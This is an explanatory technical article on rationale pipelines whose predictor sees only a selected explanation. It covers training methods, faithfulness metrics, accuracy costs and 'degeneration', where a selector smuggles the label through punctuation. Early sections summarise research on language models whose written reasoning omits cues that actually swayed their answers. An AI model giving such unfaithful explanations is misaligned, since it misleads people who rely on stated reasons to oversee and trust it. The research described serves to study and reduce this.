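# Faithful-by-construction rationale pipelines as an alternative to training for faithfulness

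## What it means for an explanation to be faithful by construction

Systems that classify text or answer questions often give a reason with the answer. A sentiment classifier may highlight words in a film review as its reason for labeling the review positive, and a large language model may write out several steps of reasoning. People use these reasons to decide whether to trust an answer, to find the source of an error, or to check that a decision did not depend on something like an applicant's sex. All of these uses assume that the stated reason produced the answer. Rationale pipelines are designed to make this assumption true. One component reads the input and produces an explanation, and a separate component computes the answer from the explanation alone.

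### Faithfulness, plausibility and training

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that conflating the two is dangerous. In one common design, for example, a model reaches its decision and an additional component then writes a justification in ordinary language. That component is trained on justifications that people wrote, so it learns to produce the sort of text a person would write, but nothing in the training ties the text to the computation behind the decision. The resulting explanation can be fluent and sensible but wrong about the model, which Jacovi and Goldberg suspect may be worse than having no convincing explanation at all.

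A model's answer can have a cause that a reader would not suspect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a case in which the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short animation script. The script contained a function that returns random numbers, and the model misstated their range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had been misleading the model, but the researchers had to experiment on the input to establish this. The paper points out that true causes are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

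A model's explanations can be unfaithful, but it would be wrong to assume that they usually are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations help an observer to predict its behaviour. For the smallest model in the study, Qwen 3 0.6B, observers were right 65.7 per cent of the time without the explanations and 69.5 per cent with them, so the explanations carried a little information about the model.

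One approach is to train a model to give more faithful explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) planted cues in two-option questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and ran the model with and without the cue. A second language model read the written reasoning and predicted the answer the first model would give without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the prediction was right. The researchers then trained it towards the successful reasoning and away from the rest. Detection of the cues' influence rose by 35 points on a score that balances missed cues against false alarms. The gain was only 2 points on more general variations of the questions, and the improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an option.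 These gains do not guarantee faithfulness, because the trained model still reads the whole question when it answers, and a part that the reasoning omits may still affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues got better generalization by training models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, but training the models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

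### The pipeline and the exact guarantee

Pipelines leave the explaining model's habits alone and restrict what the answering component receives. Write x for the input, e for the explanation and y for the answer. Then

e = f(x), y = g(e).

The first stage, f, reads the whole input x and produces an explanation e. The second stage, g, receives only e. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a version for text, in which a selector chooses words and a predictor works only from those words. The chosen words, called the rationale, are meant to be interpretable and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The selector's choices form a mask M of zeros and ones, which turns a text of T words into e = (M₁x₁, …, M_T x_T), so each word with a zero drops out. This design is called select-then-predict. In the other main design, f is a language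 model that translates a question into a program, and g is a solver, such as a Python interpreter, that runs it.

The phrase "by construction" comes from Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They trained and tested their predictor only on extracted passages, so the passage a user reads is the only part of the document the predictor had. This would be true even if the method of choosing passages were crude or misguided, so the scores used to choose them need not be faithful to anything.

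The pipeline's structure guarantees that changing the rest of x cannot change y if e stays the same. If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), because g is a function of e. (If g involves chance, the probabilities of the answers stay the same.) This holds even for untested inputs, however complicated g is.

Faithfulness by construction requires that the predictor g receive nothing except the explanation e. If the selector passed on a network's internal representation of a word instead of the word itself, information from the excluded words could also reach g. As Jain and colleagues explain, that representation may encode information from every other word in the text in modern language models. This is also why a heatmap of attention weights, which shows how heavily a network weighted each position, can mislead. If the mask replaces the excluded words with zeros, the predictor also receives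 the length of the text and the position of each selected word. Those facts are then part of e, although a user who reads the highlighted words is unlikely to think of them as part of the explanation.

The guarantee can also hold but be useless. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) observe in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that a selector is free to pass on the whole text, which leaves an ordinary classifier and no "rest of x" for the guarantee to cover. In practice, when Jain and colleagues reimplemented two earlier selectors, both tended to pass on either all of the text or none of it, and the researchers had to impose a fixed length.

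### Certification of exclusion

Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call the advantage of this design "certification of exclusion", which guarantees that any input the selector leaves out contributes nothing to the prediction. They contrast it with attention, where a low-weight word can still affect the result considerably. The guarantee holds for the second stage, but it doesn't mean that the excluded words made no difference to the system as a whole, because f processes them before excluding them, and changing them may lead f to select a different e.

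Suppose a selector reads the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" and passes exactly one word to a predictor, giving priority to the strongest opinion word after "but". The predictor answers "positive" to "superb" and "negative" to "drags" or "wooden". The table shows the original review and four edits.

| Review | Word passed on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plot drags, but the acting is superb | superb | positive |
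| The plot flies, but the acting is superb | superb | positive |
| The plot drags, but the dialogue is superb | superb | positive |
| The plot drags, but the acting is wooden | wooden | negative |
| The acting is superb, but the plot drags | drags | negative |

Changing "drags" to "flies" or "acting" to "dialogue" cannot affect the answer here, because the selector still passes only "superb" to the predictor. We can know this without testing the predictor. Changing "superb" to "wooden" does change the answer, and the new explanation shows the new word.

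The last edit only swaps the two halves of the sentence, and the answer reverses. The word "but" determined the answer in both orders, yet it appears in neither explanation. Each explanation is still faithful in the sense above, because the predictor received only "superb" in one case and only "drags" in the other. A user who sees "superb" can correctly conclude that "drags" never reached the predictor, but would be wrong to conclude that the complaint about the plot played no part in the verdict, because the selector took it as input when choosing "superb".

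### What the guarantee leaves open

In the example, we know why f chose e only because we stipulated a rule. A real selector is usually a neural network, and Jain and colleagues concede that their approach does not readily reveal why it selected a particular rationale. A later section discusses whether anything can be done about this.

They also concede that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the rationale. This matters little when the rationale is a single word, but rationales are often long. In their film-review data, the documents average about 730 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the rationale takes up 30 per cent, or more than two hundred tokens. The predictor may rely on all of them or on two. The construction guarantees only that the predictor did not use the excluded words, not that any included word mattered. A predictor that answered "positive" to everything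 would satisfy this guarantee. The solver design is much better in this respect, because anyone with the patience can follow a program line by line.

A reader may also interpret e differently from how g uses it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that was favourable about a beer's appearance, from which the selector passed on only a full stop. The predictor correctly answered "positive" because the presence of a full stop had become associated with favourable reviews during training. Liu and colleagues say they picked the example for effect, but it is legitimate, since the full stop did produce the answer and a reader learns nothing about the beer from it.

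*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) rejects demanding plausible explanations as a remedy. It treats the wish to convince as an incentive of the explainer, and its pursuit in AI explanations as an ethical issue. Testing what people can do with the rationale is more useful. Jain and colleagues gave human annotators passages from 100 test documents per task and asked them to supply the label. On film reviews, the annotators were right 92 per cent of the time with the system's continuous passages, 99 per cent with passages chosen by people, and 84 per cent with passages chosen at random. On a reading-comprehension task, the figures were 69, 87 and 65 per cent. The system's rationales were therefore usable on film reviews but hardly better than random ones on the harder task, where the four-point gap corresponds to four documents. Even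 a high figure would show only that people can reach the same label from the passage, perhaps by different reasoning from the predictor's.

### Faithful in which sense?

In practice, "faithful" does not have one meaning. Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, conclusions can vary across tasks and models because the proxies rest on different assumptions. Two popular measures for rationales are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when only the rationale is kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the rationale is deleted, so a large fall is good.

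*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four input features that gives a particular input a score of 20. Sufficiency favours the rationale {2, 3} because keeping only those features leaves a score of 7, compared with 6 for {3, 4}. Comprehensiveness favours {3, 4} because deleting those features leaves a score of 1, compared with 5 for {2, 3}. A third measure, infidelity, tests whether numerical importance weights predict how the score changes when features change. It ranks first an explanation whose top features are 1 and 2, which ranks last on the other two measures. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals occur, but it does show that calling an explanation "faithful" has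 no definite meaning until the measure is specified.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to the explanation itself. A bare rationale can claim either that the answer depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it, and accuracy means something different in each case. In a pipeline, the answer is by definition the predictor's response to the rationale, so the rationale is always enough for the second stage. But the answer may not depend on those particular words. In the review "The score is glorious and the acting is superb", a selector might pass on "superb". If that word were deleted, the selector might pass on "glorious" instead, and the answer would stay positive. The original rationale would then score poorly on comprehensiveness, even though it was all the predictor saw.

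Training for faithfulness requires the same choice, which researchers make when they write the training objective. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties for poor sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness to the usual objective of getting the answer right, with an adjustable weight on each. The resulting model improves on those two measures to the extent that the optimization succeeds. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating faithfulness is still an open problem with many applicable measures, and their framework would accept others.

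The right sense of faithfulness depends on the use. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of this rule, which Shanklin and colleagues take as their case study, requires those reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". Part of the purpose is to discourage discrimination, since a lender could otherwise report an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic had decided the case. A lender might use a select-then-predict system whose selector reads the whole application and passes only two lines about income to the predictor. A notice citing those lines would accurately list everything the predictor scored. But if the selector had chosen them because of the applicant's sex, the notice would omit a factor that the system had considered.

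## Building a select-then-predict classifier

A select-then-predict classifier is harder to train than an ordinary one because the training data usually contain only documents and their labels. Labels are enough to train the predictor, but the selector has no correct masks to learn from, so it has to learn which words to select from how well the predictor does with them. Methods for doing this differ in accuracy and stability, but they all give the same faithfulness guarantee, which depends only on what the predictor receives.

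### Training both components together

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a system to predict beer reviewers' ratings of appearance, smell and palate from a few words of each review. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Their selector is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and carries information forward as it goes. It reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of entering the rationale. A random draw from these probabilities produces the mask M. In the simplest version, the draw for one word does not depend on the draws for the others. A more elaborate version takes earlier draws into account, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The predictor then reads the selected words and outputs a rating, g(M, x). For a review with the true rating y, the cost of a mask is

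cost(M) = (g(M, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ M_t + λ₂ Σ |M_t − M_{t−1}|

The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term penalises each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalises each switch between selected and unselected text. Suppose a review has ten words and the selector keeps three. The mask 0011100000, which selects an unbroken phrase, contains two switches, while 0100100010, which selects scattered words, contains six. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the penalty is 3λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 7λ₁ for the phrase and 3λ₁ + 12λ₁ = 15λ₁ for the scattered words. If both masks lead to the same prediction, training favours the phrase.

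The penalty for a modest rationale is nearly as large as the typical prediction error. The average review has about 145 words, and the researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004. At 0.0003, the penalty for selecting a single phrase of twenty words is 0.0072, while a network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087. λ₁ controls the length only indirectly, so a builder who wants rationales of a particular length has to try several values.

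Training adjusts both networks to minimize the expected cost, which is the average over all masks weighted by their probability under the selector:

minimize Σ E[cost(M)], with M drawn from p(M | x)

The sum runs over the training reviews.

### Why the gradient is noisy

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This works for the predictor, whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, but the selector samples a mask of zeros and ones. A small change to the selector might raise a word's probability of being selected from 0.50 to 0.51, but the sampled value is still either 0 or 1, so the gradient cannot pass back through the sample to the selector.

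One could avoid sampling by adding up the cost of every possible mask, but a review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, or about 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues instead used a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

∇E[cost(M)] = Σ cost(M) ∇p(M | x) = E[cost(M) ∇log p(M | x)]

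The last expression is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The algorithm draws some masks, computes the loss for each, and makes those with high loss less likely relative to those with low loss.

The gradient estimate is correct on average but can be far off for any one sample. Suppose the selector only decides whether to keep the word "superb", and keeps it with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.1 if it keeps the word and 0.5 if it does not. The true gradient with respect to the probability is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so raising the probability lowers the expected loss. A sample that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.1/0.5 = +0.2, and a sample that omits it gives −0.5/0.5 = −1.0. These average to −0.4, but neither is close to it, and +0.2 has the wrong sign. The problem is worse with a hundred words, because one loss has to serve as feedback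 on a hundred choices.

This noise affected results when Jain and colleagues rebuilt the method with BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and trained it from five random starting points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences labeled positive or negative, its macro F1 ranged from .47 to .84. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each class, then averages those scores, with a maximum of 1.

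When training did succeed, the selector found sensible passages. In the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues checked whether the selected words lay in sentences that people had marked as being about the aspect in question. For appearance, 96 per cent did when the selector chose 14 per cent of the text, compared with 81 per cent for the words with the highest attention weights. For palate, the selector scored 80 per cent and attention 65 per cent. The researchers had made the task easier by removing many reviews to reduce the correlation between the ratings for different aspects. In the full data that correlation averages 63.5 per cent, so a model can often predict the rating for smell from a remark about taste.

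They also used rationales to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum. Searching with the full body of a question scored 53.0 on a measure that rewards ranking similar questions near the top. Searching with a rationale of about 12 per cent of the words scored 54.6, and searching with the title alone scored 60.0. Discarding text can therefore help a little when most of it is irrelevant, although the title was a better summary than anything the selector found.

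### Making the mask differentiable

Bastings, Aziz and Titov removed the need for REINFORCE by changing how the random draw works. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, the selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b, instead of one probability. The mask value h then comes from a random number u between 0 and 1 in these steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

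t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first formula turns u into a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on a and b. The next stretches that draw to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, for example from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1. The last sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 1, k is simply u. A draw of u = 0.05 then gives t = −0.04 and h = 0, so the word is excluded. A draw of 0.95 gives t = 1.04 and h = 1, and a draw of 0.5 gives h = 0.5.

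All the randomness is now in u, which does not depend on the selector. If u stays at 0.5 and a rises from 1 to 1.2, h moves from 0.50 to about 0.57. This slightly changes the predictor's error, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust a. The new distribution also has an exact formula for the probability that h is zero, and hence for the expected number of selected words. The researchers could therefore set a target share of text, and the training procedure adjusted the penalty until it reached that share. When they tried the same adjustment with the older yes-or-no draws, training became unstable and the selector sometimes chose every word.

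The new method was more precise on the beer reviews. For palate, 90 per cent of the words it selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80 per cent for the paper's reimplementation of the older method. On five-class SST, it classified 45.8 per cent of sentences correctly using about 40 per cent of the text. The older method classified 42.2 per cent correctly, and a model given the full text classified 47.4 per cent correctly.

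The drawback is that some mask values are still fractions after training. If a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the system uses the expected value, and the word reaches the predictor at reduced strength. Excluded words still have a weight of exactly zero, so certification of exclusion holds. But the predictor's input now includes the weights, and a display that highlights every selected word equally omits them.

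### Training the components separately

Jain and colleagues avoided both the noisy gradient and the fractional mask by not training the selector and predictor together. Their method is called FRESH, for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, and it has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the support model, on full documents and their labels.
2. Use the support model to give every word an importance score.
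3. Turn the scores into a mask with a fixed rule, such as keeping the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the words.
4. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the selected words and the original labels.

To classify a new document, the system scores its words, applies the rule and gives the selected words to the predictor. The researchers tried two kinds of score. One was BERT's attention to each word from the summary position it uses for classification. The other was a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the support model's output is to a small change in the word's representation.

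Attention weights can misrepresent the model they come from, but this does no harm here because the system never uses that model's answer. For example, the support model might rely mainly on "but" to classify a review while its attention weights are highest on "superb". The weights only need to pick out words that a separate classifier can use to make its prediction.

Poor importance scores reduce the classifier's accuracy but not its faithfulness. On SST, the predictor scored .81 with spans chosen by attention and .70 with spans chosen by gradients. On MultiRC, where the system reads a passage and judges whether a proposed answer to a question about it is true, the predictor scored .63 with attention and .67 with gradients. A builder cannot tell in advance which scoring method will work better and has to try both.

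Separate training was also more stable. With attention-based spans, the score on SST varied only between .80 and .82 across starting points. FRESH has no λ₁ or λ₂ to tune, but with the older method the researchers had to search for good values again whenever they changed the rationale length.

### How long, and in what shape

The rule in step 3 must set the rationale's length. For datasets with human-annotated rationales, Jain and colleagues used the average length of those rationales, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent of the document. For other datasets, they used 20 per cent. A shorter rationale shows the user more precisely which text the predictor received, but it usually lowers accuracy.

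The rule must also specify whether to keep the k highest-scoring words wherever they appear or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score. Keeping scattered words gave slightly higher accuracy in some cases, such as .91 against .88 on the news-classification dataset AGNews, but the results were generally close.

The rationale's shape makes more difference to readers. In the user study by Jain and colleagues, three annotators tried to predict each label from the rationale alone, and the majority answer counted. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the rationale's readability from 1 to 5. On MultiRC, FRESH's unbroken spans scored 3.68 for readability, while its scattered words scored 2.50. The gap was smaller on film reviews, where the spans scored 3.88 and the scattered words 3.63. Annotators were also more accurate with the spans, by five points on film reviews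 and four on MultiRC.

These ratings show that people prefer unbroken text, but they are little help in judging whether the selector chose well. Unbroken spans taken at random from the film reviews scored 3.80 for readability, almost the same as the 3.82 for passages that people had marked. On MultiRC, the harder task, annotators were no more confident with FRESH's spans (2.78 on average) than with random ones (2.85), and they were more confident with passages chosen by people (3.50). Spans from the jointly trained selector did worse still, with annotators getting only 57 per cent of the answers right, eight points fewer than with random spans. Jain and colleagues conclude that their rationales are "reasonably plausible", which seems fair for film reviews but generous for MultiRC.

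### Selecting whole sentences

Sentences are easier to read than individually selected words, and a document has far fewer sentences than words. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoid the sampling problem by running the classifier separately on every sentence, together with the question or claim that the document is supposed to settle. The system learns which sentence to base its prediction on.

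For each sentence i, BERT produces a score for every possible label. The highest of these scores serves as the system's confidence in that sentence, c_i. Training then converts the confidences into weights that add up to 1 and minimizes the weighted prediction loss:

w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ), minimize Σ w_i · loss_i

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour the most confident sentence. If a document has two sentences with losses of 0.1 and 2.0, equal weights give a total of 1.05, while putting 90 per cent of the weight on the first reduces it to 0.29. Training therefore increases the confidence of sentences that lead to the right label. The weights must add up to 1. Otherwise the system could keep lowering the total by making every confidence more negative, without learning the task.

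To classify a new document, the system predicts a label from each sentence, then uses the most confident prediction as the answer and the corresponding sentence as the rationale. A single network both selects and predicts, but the design is faithful by construction because the network processes each sentence in a separate pass, so the answer depends only on the selected sentence and the question. The system can also select no sentence and answer from the question alone.

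Trained without marked rationales, a select-then-predict classifier nearly matched BERT with the full document on FEVER, where the system decides whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim. It scored 90.1 out of 100 in macro F1, compared with 90.2 for BERT. On MultiRC it scored 65.2 against BERT's 67.3, with large differences between runs. On film reviews it scored 53.3 against BERT's 90.1.

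### Using rationales that people have marked

Some datasets show which words to select. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets, including film reviews, medical trial reports and FEVER, in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The annotators agreed fairly well about what counts as evidence. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their scores ranged from .62 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to .85 on FEVER, although the FEVER figure rests on only 24 documents. DeYoung and colleagues cite research which found that, for some tasks, asking annotators to mark their reasons added little to the effort of labeling.

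With such data, a builder can train the selector directly to reproduce the human choices. The predictor still receives only the selected words, so the guarantee holds. Accuracy gains vary. When Jain and colleagues added human rationales to FRESH, performance improved slightly on Evidence Inference, where the system reports what a medical trial found about a treatment, and did not improve on MultiRC. The older, jointly trained method gained considerably on Evidence Inference, probably because it had more trouble finding good passages on its own.

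Training on human rationales improves passage selection more than label prediction. In Glockner and colleagues' experiments on FEVER, it raised the sentence-selection score from 79.7 to 91.9 but the label score only from 90.1 to 90.7. Film reviews were the exception, with the label score rising from 53.3 to 85.6.

Glockner and colleagues nevertheless regard rationales learned without human examples as more trustworthy, because such a system selects a sentence only if it helps with the task. When their unsupervised system correctly judged a MultiRC answer to be false, it had chosen one of the sentences that people marked in only 36 per cent of cases. Supervision raised this to 80 per cent. The explanations looked better, but the system had been able to reach the same answers without those sentences. A developer who wants to know which shortcuts a dataset allows learns more from the unsupervised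 version.

### What extraction cost in accuracy

The table compares FRESH with BERT trained on full documents and with the jointly trained method of Lei and colleagues, rebuilt on BERT. All scores are macro F1 from Jain and colleagues' 2020 experiments. The Evidence Inference texts are abstracts instead of full articles.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Tokens kept (approx.) | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
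|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 3 | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| AGNews | 20% | 6 | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 35 | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Movies | 30% | 218 | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 59 | .68 | .67 | .64 |

Each figure for FRESH and for joint training is the best of several variants, chosen after seeing the test scores, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. Jain and colleagues also tested the differentiable mask, which scored lower, with .60 on SST and .44 on MultiRC. That comparison is probably unfair, because they did not tune the mask's settings, and they note that replacing words with zeros, as this method does, may disrupt a model like BERT.

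FRESH lost one to five points on four of the five datasets and nine on SST. The losses look larger as a proportion of the errors. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* reports how much each method increased error compared with a similar model that used the full text. For FRESH, the increase was 90 per cent on SST, 50 on AGNews, 20 on Movies and none on MultiRC. The SST figure follows from the table above, where the shortfall from a perfect score rises from .10 to .19.

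These percentages are sensitive to rounding. On Movies the shortfall rises from .05 to .06, but the published scores have only two decimal places, so the true increase could be anywhere from nothing to over 40 per cent. The compilation also mixes published scores with Jacovi and Goldberg's own runs, which may be why some entries do not match the table. Jain and colleagues' scores imply an increase of about 3 per cent on MultiRC, where the compilation lists none, and about 19 per cent on Evidence Inference, where it lists 9.76. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using the compilation to rank methods, since the underlying models differ. In their compilation, the differentiable mask's errors rose by 3 per cent on SST and by 199 per cent on AGNews.

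Jacovi and Goldberg contrast select-then-predict systems with people, who can highlight the evidence for a decision without making the decision any worse. People decide with the whole text in view and highlight afterwards, whereas a select-then-predict system has to decide from the highlight and cannot use any helpful word that the selector misses.

### Why some tasks resist extraction

Selecting a rationale is more likely to remove needed evidence from a short text than from a long one. An average SST sentence has 17 tokens, so FRESH's predictor had to classify it from about three. A film review of more than 700 tokens usually repeats its opinion several times, so a 200-token rationale is likely to include it.

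Film reviews are hard to classify when the rationale is a single sentence. Glockner and colleagues cite a negative review that praises two actors, a subplot and another performance in four consecutive sentences before concluding that the film fails. Nobody could infer the verdict from any one of those four sentences. In training, the system has to learn either that clear praise can mean a negative label or to give clear praise less weight. Without human rationales, their system identified 93 per cent of the negative reviews in the development data but only 32 per cent of the positive ones. FRESH lost one point on the same kind of review, so the obstacle was the size of the selection, not the subject.

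Other tasks depend on a relation between texts. In natural language inference, the system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Bastings, Aziz and Titov point out that selecting words from the two sentences independently makes no sense, since a word in one matters only because of a word in the other. They instead used their differentiable mask to choose which pairs of words to compare. With only 8.5 per cent of the pairs remaining, accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.5 per cent. A rationale made of word pairs is more informative about this task than a highlighted passage, but harder to read.

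A passage can also depend on text outside it. If the selected sentence begins with "She", the predictor cannot resolve the pronoun, and Glockner and colleagues had no solution for this. They recommend showing users the selected sentence in its context, which helps the reader but not the predictor.

Extraction lowered scores only slightly on MultiRC, partly because the full-text model was not combining sentences in the first place. The dataset's questions were written to require several sentences, but Glockner and colleagues found that a system that could use only one did about as well as BERT with the whole passage. BERT scored 93.3 on the questions that all three of their best single-sentence models got right and 11.8 on those that none did, though sorting questions by difficulty would produce some gap of this kind anyway. A simple formula that counted words shared between a sentence, the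 question and the answer scored 58.1 on the whole test set, not far below BERT. When the researchers deleted the marked evidence from the passages, BERT still recognized 82 per cent of the false answers, apparently because it treated a lack of support as a reason to answer "false". The small loss on MultiRC therefore may not mean that reading comprehension suits extraction well, since a model that did combine sentences would probably lose more.

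### Later pretrained models

Replacing the small recurrent networks used in most jointly trained systems with a pretrained model can make the selected passages worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recurrent network with BERT in four joint-training methods. On reviews of beer aroma, overlap with human rationales fell by about 10 to 15 points for each method, for example from 41.8 to 32.0 for the original design of Lei and colleagues. The classifier often still gave the right label, sometimes from tokens such as prepositions and punctuation, a failure related to degeneration.

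Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how such models represent words. Every layer of BERT mixes information from the whole text into each word's representation. By the last layer, the words of a review have such similar representations that a selector using that layer has trouble telling a useful word from a comma. The researchers found that representations within a text varied far less in the final layer than in earlier ones, both in BERT and in two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

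They divide one BERT model between selection and prediction. The first seven of its twelve layers select the words, discarding irrelevant ones in stages, and the other five make the prediction. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which discourages it from adapting to a bad selection. With 10 per cent of the text selected, the overlap with human rationales for aroma rose to 64.0. The classifier was not always more accurate, however. Its accuracy on aroma was 85.5 per cent, while a competing method reached 90.0 per cent with an overlap of only 33.2.

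Dividing a model in this way can break the guarantee of faithfulness if done carelessly. Yuan and colleagues define the rationale as the selected words and specify that the predictor uses nothing else after training. However, a model's later layers normally take the internal states of its earlier layers as input, and Yuan and colleagues' predictor does this during training, when it learns from the full text. If a builder let those states reach the predictor after training, even only the states of the selected words, the system would no longer be faithful by construction.

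Larger models improved predictions more than rationales. With about 20 per cent of the text selected, replacing BERT with a version that has twice as many layers raised accuracy on beer appearance from 86.3 to 92.1 per cent, but overlap with human rationales hardly changed, going from 89.0 to 88.3. The results for RoBERTa were similar. The main comparisons by Yuan and colleagues include neither a classifier trained on the full text nor a separately trained pipeline like FRESH, so they do not establish how much accuracy these models lose by predicting from extracted text. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also starts from the two-model game that Lei and colleagues introduced nine years earlier.

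## Testing whether the rationale carries a hidden signal

A select-then-predict classifier can be accurate and faithful by construction while its rationales explain nothing. The construction only controls which words reach the predictor. Readers naturally assume that the predictor also responds to what those words mean, but joint training doesn't require this. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label itself, and the predictor can then recover that label from any consistent difference in what the selector passes on for each class.

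### Degeneration

Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). Their simplest example is an invented two-class task in which the full text always determines the label. The selector passes on only the first word of the text for one class and only the last word for the other. The predictor can then classify every text correctly from the position of the selected word, whatever that word is. The one-word rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does, but a user who reads it learns almost nothing about the text.

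This code works only if the predictor has the word's original position, as it does when the mask replaces the excluded words with zeros. Deleting the excluded words would stop this code from working, but the selector could still signal the class through its choice of words. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that passes on a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other.

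*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested whether a trained system would degenerate by running the method of Lei and colleagues on passages about a beer's appearance, with a penalty for rationales that took up more than 20 per cent of the words or had more than three separate pieces. One positive review praised the beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the selector chose "dark-brown/black color". From a negative review that compared the beer to swamp water, it chose "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". The system classified 76.4 per cent of the development reviews correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that read the full text. The paper's own method, described below, chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the first review and classified 80.4 per cent correctly.

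Their explanation is that most of these passages begin with the beer's colour, so the selector could learn to use some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Such a code might work less well on new reviews, which would explain the lower accuracy. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because reviewers may prefer the look of dark beers to that of pale ones, in which case "yellow" would be weak evidence of a low rating rather than a code.

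### How selection creates a correlation

Degeneration can occur even when the data has no faults. Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each containing at least one comma and one full stop. The selector picks only a comma from 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and only a full stop from each of the others.

| | Positive | Negative | Probability of "positive" |
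|---|---|---|---|
| Review contains a comma | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Selector passes on a comma | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Selector passes on a full stop | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

In the full text, a comma carries no information about the label. But once the selector has chosen the rationales, a predictor that answers "positive" when given a comma and "negative" when given a full stop is right for 180 of the 200 reviews. The information comes from the selector, which must already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones to choose the punctuation this way.

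Such a code can begin by accident. Suppose an untrained selector passes on a comma for 55 of 100 positive reviews and 45 of 100 negative ones, and a full stop for the rest. The predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.55 when it receives a comma and 0.45 when it receives a full stop. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, so a positive review has a loss of 0.60 with a comma and 0.80 with a full stop. Training therefore pushes the selector towards commas for positive reviews. This makes the comma a better indicator of a positive review, which strengthens the push.

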